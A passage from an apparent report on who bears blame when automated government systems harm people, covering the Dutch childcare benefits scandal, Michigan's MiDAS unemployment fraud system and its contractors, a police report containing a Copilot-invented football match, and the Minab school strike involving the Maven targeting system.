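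Parents could still go to court, but the tax office had sought and obtained rulings that confirmed its approach. The highest court for these disputes, a separate division of the Council of State, accepted the all-or-nothing approach for years and set aside the general principles of good administration, which require officials to act proportionately. It changed course on 23 October 2019.

Judges made the change by reinterpreting the law, without waiting for parliament to rewrite it, so a milder reading had probably been open to them all along. The House of Representatives committee similarly concludes that the courts helped to sustain a harshness beyond what the law prescribed. If the statute had required full repayment, the tax office and the judges could say that they had only applied it. As it was, parliament wrote a rigid law, officials chose a severe reading of it, and judges upheld that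 reading when they could have rejected it.

### Whom each investigation blamed

Three investigations divided the blame differently, largely because they had different tasks. The data protection regulator judged only how the tax office handled nationality. The 2020 parliamentary committee asked what ministers and top officials had known about the campaign against fraud. *Blind voor mens en recht* ("Blind to people and the law"), published by the House of Representatives in 2024, reports on a broader inquiry into fraud policy across benefits and social security.

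| | Regulator, 2020–2021 | Parliamentary committee, 2020 | Parliamentary inquiry, 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parliament | Not examined | Passed an inflexible law without a hardship clause | Passed poor laws, failed to repair them and pressed for toughness |
| Ministers | Finance minister legally answerable for the tax office's use of data | Shared blame for the law; none took responsibility for the whole affair | Designed bad laws and imposed cuts without regard to their effects |
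| Officials | Used nationality unlawfully and in a discriminatory way; gave false information | Treated parents as a group and wrongly branded them fraudsters | Acted unlawfully and ignored safeguards on data |
| Judges | Not examined | Neglected their duty to protect individuals | Knew of the devastating results and ignored them |

The data protection regulator had the narrowest task and reached the clearest result. Data protection law makes a "controller" answerable for personal data, and the tax office's controller was the finance minister. In November 2021, Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens' *Besluit tot boeteoplegging* (2021) fined the minister €2.75 million: €750,000 for keeping the second nationalities of Dutch citizens, €1 million for the nationality indicator in the model and €1 million for using nationality in fraud investigations. The regulator exceeded the usual maximum of €750,000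 per violation for the two practices it considered discriminatory. The fines could cover only conduct since January 2016, when the regulator gained the power to impose them.

The minister accepted the findings. But the fines were imposed on the office of minister rather than on the minister personally, so public money presumably paid them. They also did not establish which officials had put nationality into the model or left it there.

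Amnesty thinks the regulator's finding of discrimination by nationality did not go far enough, and calls the model racial profiling. It argues that using nationality to look for suspects reveals a belief that ethnicity and crime are connected. The regulator considered race but found too little evidence that the tax office had intended or could have foreseen a distinction by ethnicity. The regulator's narrower conclusion seems easier to defend for the model alone, since its nationality indicator marked a German as a risk but not a Dutch citizen of Turkish descent. Amnesty's criticism is stronger for the searches for Ghanaians and Bulgarians, where staff selected people only because of their nationality.

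According to the 2020 committee, ministers received a series of warnings, each of which made the problem look smaller than it was. Lodewijk Asscher, the social affairs minister, was in charge of childcare policy, while the finance ministry ran the tax office. In August 2013 Asscher's officials told him that full repayment was a very severe penalty for parents whom agencies had misled with offers of free childcare. Letters from victims followed. In late 2014 he heard that the tax office itself had concerns about the all-or-nothing approach. Eric Wiebes, then the junior finance minister, learned of the approach around the same time and asked questions about it, but did not change the policy. His successor, Menno Snel, thought the CAF 11 case was an isolated one and did not have a clear picture of the scale until June 2019.

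Prime Minister Mark Rutte chaired a committee of ministers on fraud from 2013. It called for a hard line across government but never specifically discussed the tax office's methods. Rutte conceded to the inquiry that this hard line might have made officials feel they could overstep boundaries.

Much of this account depends on the ministers' own testimony about what they knew, though they gave it under oath. Even if that testimony is accurate, Asscher and Wiebes had enough information by the end of 2014 to ask how many parents had to repay everything, so ignorance is a much weaker excuse for the later years than for the early ones.

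The committee could not trace responsibility much further down the hierarchy because its terms of reference excluded lower-ranking officials. They also excluded blacklists and the use of nationality in risk profiles. The committee could mention parliament's role only where that role had been prominent.

The 2024 inquiry filled some of these gaps. It blamed members of parliament and journalists for driving the tough policy, and described how budget cuts and savings targets encouraged officials to look for fraud even where there was none. It also recommended moving the judges out of the Council of State and into the ordinary judiciary. Its main conclusion is that all three branches of government failed to see the injustice. That is probably right, but Thompson warns about this kind of finding, because blaming whole branches of government holds few individuals responsible. It would be easier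 to hold someone responsible by asking a narrower question, such as who approved the automatic €3,000 threshold and what they knew about its effects.

### Whether the algorithm caused the scandal

The case against the algorithm is strongest on discrimination. For at least about two and a half years, the model made people without Dutch nationality more likely to be checked. Some of them must have had small paperwork errors that staff would otherwise never have found, so the model was, in the ordinary sense, a cause of what happened to those families. Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens reasoned similarly when it set the fines, noting that the needless use of nationality had raised applicants' risk of wrongly being treated as fraudsters. Hiding the reasons for a score may also have made things worse, because a reviewer who knows only that an application is suspicious has to look for anything wrong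 with it. Under the all-or-nothing approach, any error could be enough for a family to lose its whole allowance.

The model did not necessarily cause most of the harm. Without it, the tax office would still have had to choose some applications to check, whether at random, from tips or by hand, and any parent it chose who had made Samira's mistake would still have owed €9,000. If the tax office had kept the model but asked for proportionate repayment, the model might still have flagged Samira, perhaps unfairly, but she would have owed €180.

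The tax office was already stopping the benefits of whole groups of parents and demanding full repayment in the years before the model came into use in 2013. If the tax office's account is accurate, the later group investigations started from tips.

A rough estimate also suggests that the model selected only a minority of the victims. If staff reviewed 100 applications a month, the model would have sent them about 8,400 in the seven years before the tax office stopped using it in July 2020. That equals a fifth of the 42,000 parents who had come forward by June 2021. The estimate relies on one employee's description, and the 0.8 threshold may have produced more cases. But the model would have had to select more than 2.5 times as many applications to account for most of the victims.

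Law and policy therefore probably explain most of the damage, while the model affected who suffered it. Even the discrimination was only partly due to the model. Staff ran the searches by nationality themselves, and according to the finance minister, the tax office had added the nationality indicator because of what earlier checks had found. Despite its title, Amnesty's report describes the model as a small but important part of the scandal. The ban Amnesty proposes on self-learning algorithms in important public decisions might have prevented some of the discrimination, but it would have hardly reduced the debts.

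### Which conditions for tracing blame failed

The parties involved were mostly known. The tax office ran the model itself, so the chain of responsibility included no separate supplier or model provider. Parents knew who was demanding the money but not how the tax office had selected them.

The lack of usable records was a serious weakness. Besides the undocumented training rounds, the regulator found that an employee, citing data protection rules, had deleted the monthly overviews of applications by nationality. One overview survived in a colleague's files. The House of Representatives committee judged record-keeping poor at every ministry it examined and thought its own reconstruction was incomplete.

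Some records existed but were released too late to help. The government released the model's documents only in November 2021, with a letter to parliament (Rijksoverheid, *Kamerbrief over openbaarmaking risicoclassificatiemodel Toeslagen*, 2021). The attachments included a description of the selection process from March 2014. Five days later, parliament was still asking which factors the model had used, how much each had counted and when. The junior finance minister took up this request in a further letter (Staatssecretaris van Financiën, 2021). The ministry's follow-up study, *Analyse risicoclassificatiemodel Toeslagen*, also covers the model's use for housing benefit.

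The duty to prevent harm was clear only for personal data. The finance ministry collected the debts and the social affairs ministry set the policy, but neither was specifically responsible for checking whether repayments were proportionate to parents' mistakes. Without a hardship clause, a caseworker who noticed an absurd result had no general power to correct it.

Enforceable remedies failed most badly. Australian tribunals at least cancelled the Robodebts of people who appealed, but Dutch parents could bring a valid case in the correct court and still lose. The courts offered real protection after October 2019, and the state later set up a compensation scheme, but by then many families had spent years in debt.

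The cabinet resigned in January 2021, a month after the committee's report. By resigning, the ministers accepted collective responsibility, even those who had taken office long after the policy began. They stayed on as caretakers, and that November the regulator still addressed its fine to Wopke Hoekstra, who had been finance minister when the cabinet fell. Prosecutors decided against a criminal case. The resignation left open which individuals should answer for the all-or-nothing approach, the automatic label of gross negligence and the nationality indicator, because the 2020 inquiry had not examined lower-ranking officials and the regulator had held only the minister answerable.

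## When a contractor builds the benefits system

Agencies often hire companies to build the software that decides who receives benefits. Officials designed Robodebt themselves and the Dutch tax office ran its own risk model, so investigators of those schemes looked mainly for officials at fault. When a contractor builds the system, investigators must also work out which decisions the company made, and each side has an incentive to say the other made them. The best-documented example is probably the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System (MiDAS), which generated unemployment fraud accusations against tens of thousands of people between 2013 and 2015.

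### How responsibility moves under a contract

Contracts vary, but a typical project runs roughly like this:

1. The agency writes requirements, which include its reading of the law.
2. The supplier turns them into code and settles whatever they leave open.
3. Agency staff test the result and sign it off.
4. After launch, the two sides classify each error. If the software departs from the requirements, it has a defect, and the supplier normally repairs it under warranty. If the software follows the requirements but the requirements are wrong, the agency submits a change request and usually pays for the work.

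Responsibility shifts at sign-off, because the supplier can then say that the agency approved the system. But staff usually test whether the software meets the requirements, so a rule that wrongly labels people as fraudsters will pass if the agency asked for it. Responsibility shifts again with a change request. The agency now has to pay to correct its own rule, and must weigh the correction against everything else it wants from the supplier. The software keeps making the error while the two sides argue over whether fixing it counts as repairing a defect or making a change.

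In Michigan, the software company FAST Enterprises had to make sure under its warranty that MiDAS, the state's unemployment benefits system, did "what it's expected to do". The state's Unemployment Insurance Agency set those expectations, so a harmful rule that worked as the agency intended was not obviously a defect.

### How MiDAS found fraud

Unemployment in Michigan peaked at 15.3 per cent after the 2008 financial crisis, according to an explainer from the University of Michigan's Ford School (2024). The state's revenue fell, and its unemployment agency went into debt to the federal government. The agency wanted new software that would automate as much of its work as possible, including fraud cases.

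MiDAS went live on 1 October 2013. It used if-then rules, which the agency called logic trees, and no machine learning. In *Cahoo v. Fast Enterprises LLC*, the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan describes how a case could go from first suspicion to seized wages without anyone looking at it.

People on unemployment benefit reported their situation every two weeks, and employers reported wages every quarter. The software flagged anyone who received both wages and benefits in the same quarter. The agency then asked employers to break the pay down by week. If an employer did not, the software spread the total evenly over the 13 weeks of the quarter, which is the same mistake as Robodebt's averaging. A notice to Khadija Cole, who later sued, recorded wages of exactly $733.45 in every week from 5 April to 28 June 2014. The software calculated that the agency had overpaid her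 by $362 a week, or $4,706 in total, and added a penalty of four times that, $18,824.

Staff could also open cases by hand, for instance when an employer objected to a claim. In either case the software sent the person a questionnaire. It asked whether they had intentionally given false information and offered eight possible answers to why they had believed they were entitled to benefits. Anyone who chose "I needed the money", or answered that someone else had filed or reported for them, received a finding of intentional fraud, even if they had denied lying. So did anyone who failed to reply within 10 days online or 14 days by post.

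Many people never saw the questionnaire. The software reviewed claims up to six years old, so it often contacted people who had stopped claiming long before and had no reason to check their accounts. The emails did not mention fraud. When letters came back as undeliverable, the software kept sending mail to the same address. People had 30 days to appeal, after which the agency could take their tax refunds and part of their wages.

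Under Michigan law, fraud requires an intentional falsehood, and nothing in the software could establish intent. The agency turned off automatic fraud decisions in August 2015. That November, the US Department of Labor found that the state's practices had violated federal law, in part because the agency had inferred fraud from claimants' failure to respond.

### How many people MiDAS wrongly accused

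The most quoted figure about MiDAS is a 93 per cent error rate among 22,427 fully automated fraud findings that officials later reviewed. According to the claimants' complaint, as summarised by the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan in *Cahoo v. SAS Institute Inc*, the state's Auditor General determined that over 93 per cent of them involved no fraud. That is roughly 20,900 wrong findings. The agency has acknowledged falsely accusing about 20,000 residents in this way, according to Government Technology.

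The larger totals include cases that people helped to decide. A state spreadsheet listed 67,740 people whose fraud cases had involved MiDAS, and the 93 per cent error rate does not apply to all of them. Government Technology reported a lower but still significant error rate among about 28,000 findings with some human involvement. The often-repeated figure of 40,000 people comes from the agency's early estimate of how many the automatic decisions had affected (MIRS, *Judge Gives Final OK To UIA Fraud Lawsuit Settlement*, 2024).

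The agency also estimated that only about 14.8 per cent of its fraud findings in the period might have been fully automatic. One person could receive several findings, so this estimate would be consistent with the figure of 22,427 if MiDAS had produced about 150,000 findings, a little over two per person.

Examiners who reviewed the cases in 2017 overturned every finding that rested on a failure to reply. The agency had never proved fraud in those cases, but some of the people may still have made mistakes in their claims, and a few may have lied.

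### What the three companies supplied

The contracts and testimony in the lawsuits give an unusually clear view of who did what.

| Party | Its part in the system | What reduces its share of the fault | What increases it |
|---|---|---|---|
| FAST Enterprises | Configured almost all of MiDAS and developed templates for its letters | The agency controlled the logic trees | It may have helped to write the misleading forms |
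| SAS Institute | Supplied separate fraud-detection software that fed its analysis into MiDAS | State project managers directed its work | It had to test its software and repair defects |
| CSG Government Solutions | Advised on fraud policy, then ran the project office | It could not set policy, and it recommended human review | It proposed spreading income and pushed staff to find more fraud |
| Unemployment Insurance Agency | Wrote the rules, drafted many of the forms and collected the money | Little, since it had the final say | It dropped safeguards that CSG had recommended |

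In August 2011, FAST signed a contract to adapt an existing commercial product. By July 2020 the state had paid it more than $51 million, according to the Sugar Law Center's *He took down Michigan’s unemployment system. Now, he’s struggling to fix it*. Clayton Tierney, the agency official who led the project, testified that some FAST employees had worked on the wording of the forms, but two other agency officials testified that no contractor had been involved.

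CSG's role is harder to judge because some of its advice encouraged fraud findings and some could protect claimants. The consultants told the agency to change a culture in which staff hesitated to find fraud because the penalties seemed too harsh. They suggested removing questionnaire answers that excused people, such as one about honest mistakes. But they also wanted the form to state clearly that it concerned fraud, how much money was at stake and that a reply was required. They recommended that the software only propose a decision, for an examiner to review.

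The agency took the harsher advice and left out most of the protections. Its new form did not warn people that silence would count as fraud. Even CSG's version of human review favored the software, since an examiner who disagreed with it would have needed a manager's approval. Still, an examiner could have noticed that there was no evidence of intent, so the agency deserves most of the blame for removing human review.

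### Cahoo: suing the companies and the officials

A first lawsuit, *Zynda v. Arwood*, began in April 2015 and aimed to change the agency's practices. The claimants did not seek damages, as WKAR (2017) reported when the case ended. In the settlement, the agency agreed to notify people properly and review its earlier fraud findings.

Patti Jo Cahoo and four others sued for damages in March 2017. Cahoo had received a demand to repay $7,095 in benefits and pay a $28,380 penalty. State immunity made it difficult to sue Michigan for money in federal court, so the claimants sued the three companies, a dozen of their employees and seven agency officials. The companies argued that the case could not go ahead without the state, which had ordered and controlled the system. The judge disagreed because the claimants wanted money for past harm, which a court could award without the state in the case.

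The claims against the company employees were dismissed in 2018 because the complaint gave little more than their job titles and did not connect any of them to a particular act. The claims against Tierney were dismissed for the same reason. Later evidence showed that he had led the whole project, but the claimants could not obtain it before writing their complaint. SAS was out of the case by December 2020, before the judge weighed the evidence about the other two companies.

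FAST and CSG argued that only the agency was to blame. In December 2020, the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan rejected that argument, comparing it to the defence of "just following orders". FAST had built the system, and the judge thought it had many reasons to question the agency's orders. He called CSG a closer case. Giving advice that a client freely accepts would not have been enough to keep CSG in the lawsuit, but CSG had also managed the project on site and monitored the system's performance.

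At that stage the claimants had to show only that their injuries were "fairly traceable" to the companies. The opinion places this standard somewhere between speculation and but-for causation, which requires that the harm would not have happened without the company's conduct. The judge did not find either company liable.

The companies also argued that only the government can violate the constitutional right to due process, which includes fair notice and a hearing. In January 2022, the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan held that the companies had worked so closely with the agency that the claimants could sue them as if they were part of the state. Their staff sat beside agency staff, used state email addresses and answered informally to Tierney. The court noted that the agency had treated silence as fraud before FAST arrived, but held that FAST had still helped put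 the policy into practice and keep it running.

Meanwhile, in December 2020, the judge had refused to let the case proceed as a class action, although he saw strong evidence that the forms and notices fell short of basic due process. The agency had made so many different mistakes that its victims could not easily sue together. Some had received confusing notices and others none at all, and income spreading had affected only some cases. The judge thought a class limited to people accused only because they had not replied might have worked, but the named claimants in that group had failed to list their legal claims when they filed for bankruptcy, which made them easy for the defence to challenge.

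Most of the remaining officials and one of the claimants left the case in 2021. The last two officials were Sharon Moffett-Massey, who had run the agency from April 2014, and Stephen Geskey, who had headed its policy group. Both relied on qualified immunity, which protects American officials from damages unless they violate a right that earlier cases have clearly established. The U.S. Court of Appeals for the Sixth Circuit ruled for them in *Cahoo v. SAS Institute, Inc* (2023). The four remaining claimants had stopped receiving benefits before the agency accused them, and they had a chance to appeal before it collected any money. No earlier case had found such procedures unlawful. The majority did not decide whether the forms were constitutional or whether the two officials were responsible for them.

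FAST and CSG were the only remaining defendants. *Contractors Settle Unemployment Fraud Algorithm Lawsuit* (Muyskens, 2024) reported that the claimants dropped the suit in January 2024. The two companies had settled with the four claimants for a total of $180,000, according to InsuranceNewsNet's *4 Michiganders falsely accused of unemployment fraud settle for $180K*. As a result, no court ruled on whether a supplier that builds an unlawful system to order has to compensate the people it harms.

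### Bauserman: suing the agency

Grant Bauserman and two others sued Michigan's Unemployment Insurance Agency itself in state court in 2015. The first of their two obstacles was a filing deadline. The state's Supreme Court ruled in 2019 that Bauserman and one other claimant had met it but that the third, Karl Williams, had not, according to the Michigan Court of Appeals' *Bauserman v. Unemployment Ins. Agency*.

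The second obstacle was that Michigan's Supreme Court had never specifically held that people could claim damages for a breach of the state constitution. It did so in July 2022, by four votes to three, in *Bauserman v Unemployment Insurance Agency*. The ruling makes damages available unless the constitution leaves enforcement to another branch of government or that branch already provides an adequate remedy. Governmental immunity could not protect the agency from such a claim, according to the Institute for Justice's *Michigan*.

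In October 2022, the State of Michigan (2022) announced a $20 million settlement, using money the legislature had set aside the month before. A judge gave final approval in January 2024. Bridge Michigan reported that more than 3,000 people were to share the money, an average of less than $6,700 each.

The judge congratulated the lawyers on recovering full compensation or better for everyone they could represent within the limits the Supreme Court had set. Those limits mattered, because even by the agency's own count of about 20,000 false accusations, most of the people wrongly accused got nothing from this settlement, although some may have recovered money through the earlier review. The filing deadline fit the case especially badly, since many people learned of the accusation only when their tax refund disappeared.

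Bauserman compensated far more people than Cahoo did, but at public expense and without examining what the companies had done. The Cahoo claimants obtained evidence about the companies, but their case settled before trial.

### Three other ways of dividing the blame

In 2006 Indiana signed a ten-year contract with IBM, worth about $1.3 billion, to run much of its welfare system through call centres and online applications. Applicants complained of lost documents and wrongful refusals, and the state ended the contract in 2009. Each side then sued the other. In 2012 the trial judge found that neither side deserved to win and awarded IBM about $52 million, mostly for equipment and fees. Indiana's Supreme Court held in 2016 that IBM had seriously breached the contract, and another judge later ordered IBM to pay the state about $78 million after subtracting what the state owed the company.

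The state and IBM fought in court over who had caused the failure, but the people who had lost benefits were not parties to the case. The courts measured IBM's performance against its promises to the state, and the damages went to the state. Welfare applicants had to sue the agency separately, and in 2012 they won a ruling that its refusal notices explained too little to satisfy due process.

Bridge Michigan reported that the state later chose the consulting firm Deloitte to replace MiDAS under a $78 million contract. Deloitte also builds and runs eligibility systems for Medicaid, the American public health insurance programme for people on low incomes, in about half the states. KFF Health News found in 2024 that errors in these systems could take years to fix, and that states often paid Deloitte extra for the changes. A Deloitte executive told the outlet that the states own the systems and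 decide the policies behind them.

Tennessee began using its Deloitte-built system statewide in 2019. In 2020, people who had lost their insurance sued the head of the state's Medicaid agency, but not Deloitte. In August 2024 a federal judge ruled that the agency had violated Medicaid law, due process and disability law. Some people had lost coverage because the software did not check every category under which they might qualify. Unlike the claimants in Cahoo, the Tennessee plaintiffs were able to sue as a class, and they sought better procedures instead of damages. The ruling held the agency responsible for errors in code that Deloitte had written, which is probably the quickest way to get the errors corrected. It did not determine how much of the fault was Deloitte's.

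Telangana, a state in southern India, used a system called Samagra Vedika to combine residents' records from many government databases and find households that looked too well off for subsidised food. A private company, Posidex, supplied software to check whether records with similar names belonged to the same person. In 2024, the Reporters' Collective and Al Jazeera reported that one family had lost its food card because the system confused the father, a rickshaw puller, with a car owner who had a similar name.

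Telangana cancelled about 1.9 million food cards over several years, though not necessarily all because of this system. In 2022 India's Supreme Court ordered officials to recheck the cancellations. By that July they had processed 205,734 requests and found 15,471 of the households eligible, or 7.5 per cent. That rate is far below Michigan's 93 per cent, but each error meant a poor family had lost access to cheap food. Michigan's errors came from a bad rule written by the agency, whereas in the rickshaw puller's case the rule against car owners may have been reasonable and the supplier's software applied it to the wrong man. A supplier can hardly say that its customer ordered a false match, although the customer chose to cancel cards without checking the matches properly.

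### Whether "we built what they ordered" is a good defence

FAST, the contractor, has a fairly good defence against blame for the worst rule in MiDAS, which treated silence as fraud. A programmer who codes a client's policy is usually less at fault than the client, and the agency chose this policy before it worked with FAST. The agency alone also controlled the logic trees.

The defence is weaker for the letters. FAST's contract made it responsible for ensuring that the templates met federal and state requirements on delivery, and many of the letters never reached anyone. The defence also weakens over time, because a company that maintains a system can see what it does. The judge pointed out that CSG must have known of the problems by June 2015, when the Auditor General reported on them. CSG's knowledge matters because the harm continued. The agency switched off automatic decisions two months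 after the report, but it went on collecting old debts and garnished one claimant's wages until July 2016.

Agencies can defend themselves by saying that they could not see inside the product. Michigan's agency could hardly say this about the fraud rules, because it wrote them itself. It still used the software as an explanation long afterwards, when it replied to an audit of its fraud work that MiDAS "was not programmed" to decide certain kinds of fraud in pandemic claims (Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency, 2023). According to Michigan Capitol Confidential, the auditors said that the agency had not correctly programmed its software. Both descriptions fit the same missing function, but the agency's wording leaves out who should have asked for it.

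Officials in Telangana refused to release the matching software's source code on the grounds that Posidex had rights over it. Such secrecy makes it harder for outsiders to learn why an error happened, but an agency can still discover that errors are happening by checking a sample of decisions. If Michigan's agency had checked a random sample of 20 of its fully automatic fraud findings, it should have expected 18 or 19 to be wrong.

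### What made these failures hard to attribute

Claimants in Michigan could find out which companies had built MiDAS because the contracts named them. Identifying the people responsible within each organisation took much longer, and the delay did harm, as Tierney's early exit from the lawsuit shows.

The records were more accurate than the agency's account of them. For each stage of a case, MiDAS logged either an employee's name or the word "batch", which meant the software had acted alone. An agency witness testified that an examiner had decided Kristen Mendyk's case, but the log listed "batch" for the final stages, which were completed within seconds, between 8 p.m. and 1 a.m. Claimants could use these records only after years of litigation, long after the deadline for an ordinary appeal.

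Assigned duty was the weakest of the four conditions in Michigan. CSG's chief executive maintained that the state was responsible for deciding whether MiDAS complied with the law. FAST had promised only that its templates would meet the rules when delivered. The agency had the authority to check the whole process, from the first flag to the seizure of wages, but nobody there seems to have been assigned to do so before launch.

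Remedies existed, but victims seldom obtained them from the contractors. Four people in Michigan received money from the contractors. In Indiana, the state held the enforceable remedy against IBM, and in Tennessee, the people who had lost coverage won only against the agency.

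## When a public body relies on someone else's general-purpose model

Michigan's contractors built software for one agency and one purpose, so the contracts and code showed much of what each side had decided. But police forces, armies and consultants use general-purpose models from companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic for tasks that nobody at the provider planned, so an investigator has to look in different places.

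### What a general-purpose model adds

In an invented example, Tom works for a town council and has to advise on whether a music festival may return to a park. He asks a chatbot on his work computer whether the organiser has had trouble elsewhere. Its answer is that police shut down one of the organiser's events in another town in 2022, but no such event took place. Tom copies the sentence into his briefing, and the council refuses the licence.

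Language models generate text by predicting which words are likely to come next, and a likely sentence can be false, an error usually called a hallucination. Letting the model search the web first makes hallucinations rarer but does not eliminate them. Investigators of MiDAS could find the rule that treated silence as fraud and ask who wrote it, but Tom's chatbot contains no rule about this festival organiser. The provider knew that its model sometimes invents events, but it never decided to advise councils on festivals and probably never tested the model for that use.

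Tom also did not need anyone's approval to use the chatbot. MiDAS took a contract and years of work, but any employee with a browser can open a chatbot, so the head of an agency may sincerely believe that it does not use AI. Once Tom has pasted the chatbot's sentence into his briefing, it looks like every other sentence there. Unless he notes its source or someone recovers the chat, an investigator cannot tell whether the error came from the chatbot or from Tom misreading a website.

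There is often another supplier between the agency and the model provider. Microsoft, for example, builds its Copilot assistant largely on OpenAI's models. When a council buys Copilot, it deals with Microsoft, and OpenAI may never know that the council is using its models.

### The football match that never took place

Something close to Tom's mistake happened at West Midlands Police in England. Aston Villa, a Birmingham football club, was due to host the Israeli club Maccabi Tel Aviv on 6 November 2025. The city's Safety Advisory Group, a committee led by the council, advised on the event and relied on the police for an assessment of the risks. Andy Cooke, the head of the police inspectorate, later set out the order of events in a letter to the home secretary. According to Cooke (2026), in *Inspection of police forces’ contributions to safety advisory groups*, it ran as follows:

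- On 1 October the force held an online meeting with Dutch police about disorder in Amsterdam in November 2024, when Maccabi had played Ajax.
- On 7 October a police commander briefed the group orally. The briefing was broadly accurate.
- On 10 October a more senior commander sent the group's chair a letter that contained false statements and gave an unbalanced account of Amsterdam.
- On 16 October the police told the group that they would prefer to have no away fans. The group advised Aston Villa to give Maccabi's supporters no tickets.
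- On 24 October, after heavy public criticism, the group met to consider the question afresh, using a written police report. The ban stayed in place.

The written report stated that Maccabi's most recent match in the UK had been against West Ham United on 9 November 2023, but no such match took place.

For months the force blamed faulty "social media scraping" or mistakes in online searches, according to Computing's *West Midlands police admit AI error*. On 6 January 2026 the chief constable, Craig Guildford, told a parliamentary committee, "We do not use AI." He told the inspectors the same about this report, but another interviewee at the force told them clearly that the match came from a Copilot search. Guildford then apologised to the committee in an email, quoted in The Guardian's *West Midlands police chief apologises after AI error* (2026). He said he had been advised that the match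 came from a Google search and had honestly believed it. The home secretary said she had lost confidence in him, and he has since left the post.

Guildford's explanation is plausible, because nothing in the written report showed that the sentence came from an AI tool. It is a weaker excuse for the second hearing than for the first, because by January he had known for weeks that MPs cared about this sentence. He should have spoken directly to whoever had run the search before making a categorical denial.

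### How much blame Copilot can bear

The inspectors listed eight inaccuracies in the written report.

| Claim in the police report | What the inspectors found |
|---|---|
| Maccabi last played in the UK against West Ham | No such match; an interviewee traced it to Copilot |
| The Dutch police deployed 5,000 officers | Dutch commanders said 1,200; the force's own records said about 2,000 |
| More than 200 travelling fans had links to the Israeli military | The force had merged several sources and stated the result as fact |
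| 500 to 600 fans targeted Muslim communities | Fans targeted individuals, not residential areas |
| These fans tore down Palestinian flags | Dutch police knew of one flag pulled down; official reports recorded three incidents involving flags |
| They seriously assaulted Muslim taxi drivers | Official reports mentioned one assault on one driver |
| They threw members of the public into a river | Someone else threw a Maccabi fan into a canal |
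| Several Dutch officers suffered injuries | One officer had hearing loss |

Only the first error has a known link to Copilot. The figure of 5,000 officers looks like a human mix-up, since the Dutch commanders recalled mentioning that number in connection with a match in Paris. AI may have contributed to some of the other errors, but nobody has shown this.

The West Ham sentence was also one of the less damaging errors. As quoted in the inspectors' letter, it contains no claim of violence, whereas the canal story turned a victim into a group of attackers. Without the false match, the report would still have described Maccabi's fans as far more dangerous than the evidence supported.

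The timing further reduces Copilot's share of the blame. The group first advised a ban eight days before it received the written report, and the oral briefing on the day of that decision did not include the report's errors. Some of those errors had already appeared in the letter of 10 October, but Cooke does not say whether the false match was one of them. He thinks, however, that the commanders would have had the inaccuracies in mind when they chose what to recommend. The false match therefore probably had very little influence, if any, on the original ban, and is more likely to have helped keep it in place.

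The police watchdog, the Independent Office for Police Conduct (IOPC), describes the sequence differently. In its update of 26 August, the IOPC (2026) wrote that the 24 October briefing "underpinned" the decision to ban the fans. That could be true of the second meeting but not of the first. The inspectorate's account is more reliable on this point because the inspectors watched recordings of the group's meetings and dated each document.

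Copilot had more effect on what happened in Parliament. The chief constable denied that AI had been used, and the denial did a lot to end his career. Without the Copilot search, that denial would have been true.

It is hard to judge whether Microsoft was at fault, because the public record does not include the search or Copilot's answer. If the answer linked to a source or carried a warning, more of the fault lies with the person who copied it. Either way, checking a list of past fixtures would have exposed the error within minutes. The force's specialists should have caught it, and might have caught the canal story too, but some of the report's material never went through the intelligence unit, and the officer in charge of intelligence for the match did not help prepare the report. The failure was therefore due more to the missing check than to the choice of search tool.

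Cooke blamed confirmation bias, meaning officers gave too much weight to evidence that fitted what they already believed about the fans. He found no sign that antisemitism had influenced the recommendation. He also stressed that he was inspecting the force, not investigating any officer's conduct.

The IOPC does investigate conduct, and by August it had notified five people. Three may have committed gross misconduct: Guildford; a senior officer who led the work on the briefing; and a staff member who allegedly took false information from AI searches and did nothing to keep it out of the briefings. Two other senior officers face lesser allegations. The published allegation against Guildford concerns his oversight of the briefing and does not mention his evidence to MPs. These notifications do not mean that disciplinary proceedings will follow.

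The staff member who ran the search could easily become what Elish calls a moral crumple zone. By investigating the commanders too, the watchdog has made it less likely that one researcher will take the blame for a report that senior officers approved.

In a military setting, the same kind of mistake could have started a war. *AI-Generated "Intel" Nearly Sparked US War With China* (Walker, September 2026) described an American intelligence analysis that a person had written using an AI model's false claims about a Chinese-flagged ship supposedly carrying nuclear weapons parts to Iran.

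### The strike on the school in Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the American and Israeli war on Iran, missiles destroyed the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in the southern town of Minab. Airwars (2026), a group that documents civilian deaths, counts at least 157 people killed, most of them children. Iranian state media gave higher figures.

The chain behind the strike had the same three layers as the West Midlands Police case, on a larger scale. The US Defense Department, or Pentagon, was the user. The software company Palantir supplied the Maven Smart System, which combines satellite images, radar signals, intercepted communications and other data into one picture and suggests targets and weapons. Anthropic was a model provider. Its language model Claude became part of Maven in late 2024, according to *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026).

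The Pentagon has published no account of how the school became a target. Journalists have pieced one together from satellite images and anonymous officials:

1. The building had once belonged to a naval base of Iran's Revolutionary Guard. A fence separated it from the base by 2016, and satellite images later showed public entrances, a sports field and brightly painted walls, The New York Times (2026) reported.
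2. American databases continued to list it as a military site. One analyst noticed changes in 2019, but recorded them in a system that had no connection to the main database for targeting.
3. The Defense Intelligence Agency passed the outdated label to Central Command, the headquarters running the war, whose officers used it to set the coordinates.
4. Staff entered the site into Maven with other candidates, and Maven recommended it as a target for the first day.
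5. Senior commanders approved strikes despite warnings in the databases that the intelligence was severely out of date. Sources told CNN that they did so to save time, according to Cohen, in *US military hasn’t conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike*.

Steps 2 and 4 come from Bloomberg's reporting on the Pentagon's internal review, as summarised in Torpey's *Pentagon Investigators Say Overreliance on Palantir AI Tech Contributed to U.S. Strike* (2026). Bloomberg also reported that Central Command had cut its team for preventing civilian harm from ten people to one, and that no such team looked at the site before the launch. In the Associated Press's *As the Pentagon stays quiet, AP reconstructs a U.S. strike*, a former Pentagon official said that earlier cuts had stopped work on updating the list of schools, hospitals and other protected places, which staff already knew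 was out of date.

Early reports largely cleared the software. Officials told The New York Times in March that new technology was unlikely to have caused the error. A week later, Albergotti (2026), in *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*, cited former officers and others who blamed the people who compile target lists. He argued AI would have been unlikely to make this mistake, because a simple internet search could have revealed the school. By September, Bloomberg's sources were describing three failures: bad intelligence, old satellite images and too much trust in Maven. Some users had expected Maven to flag outdated or contradictory records, though it is unclear why.

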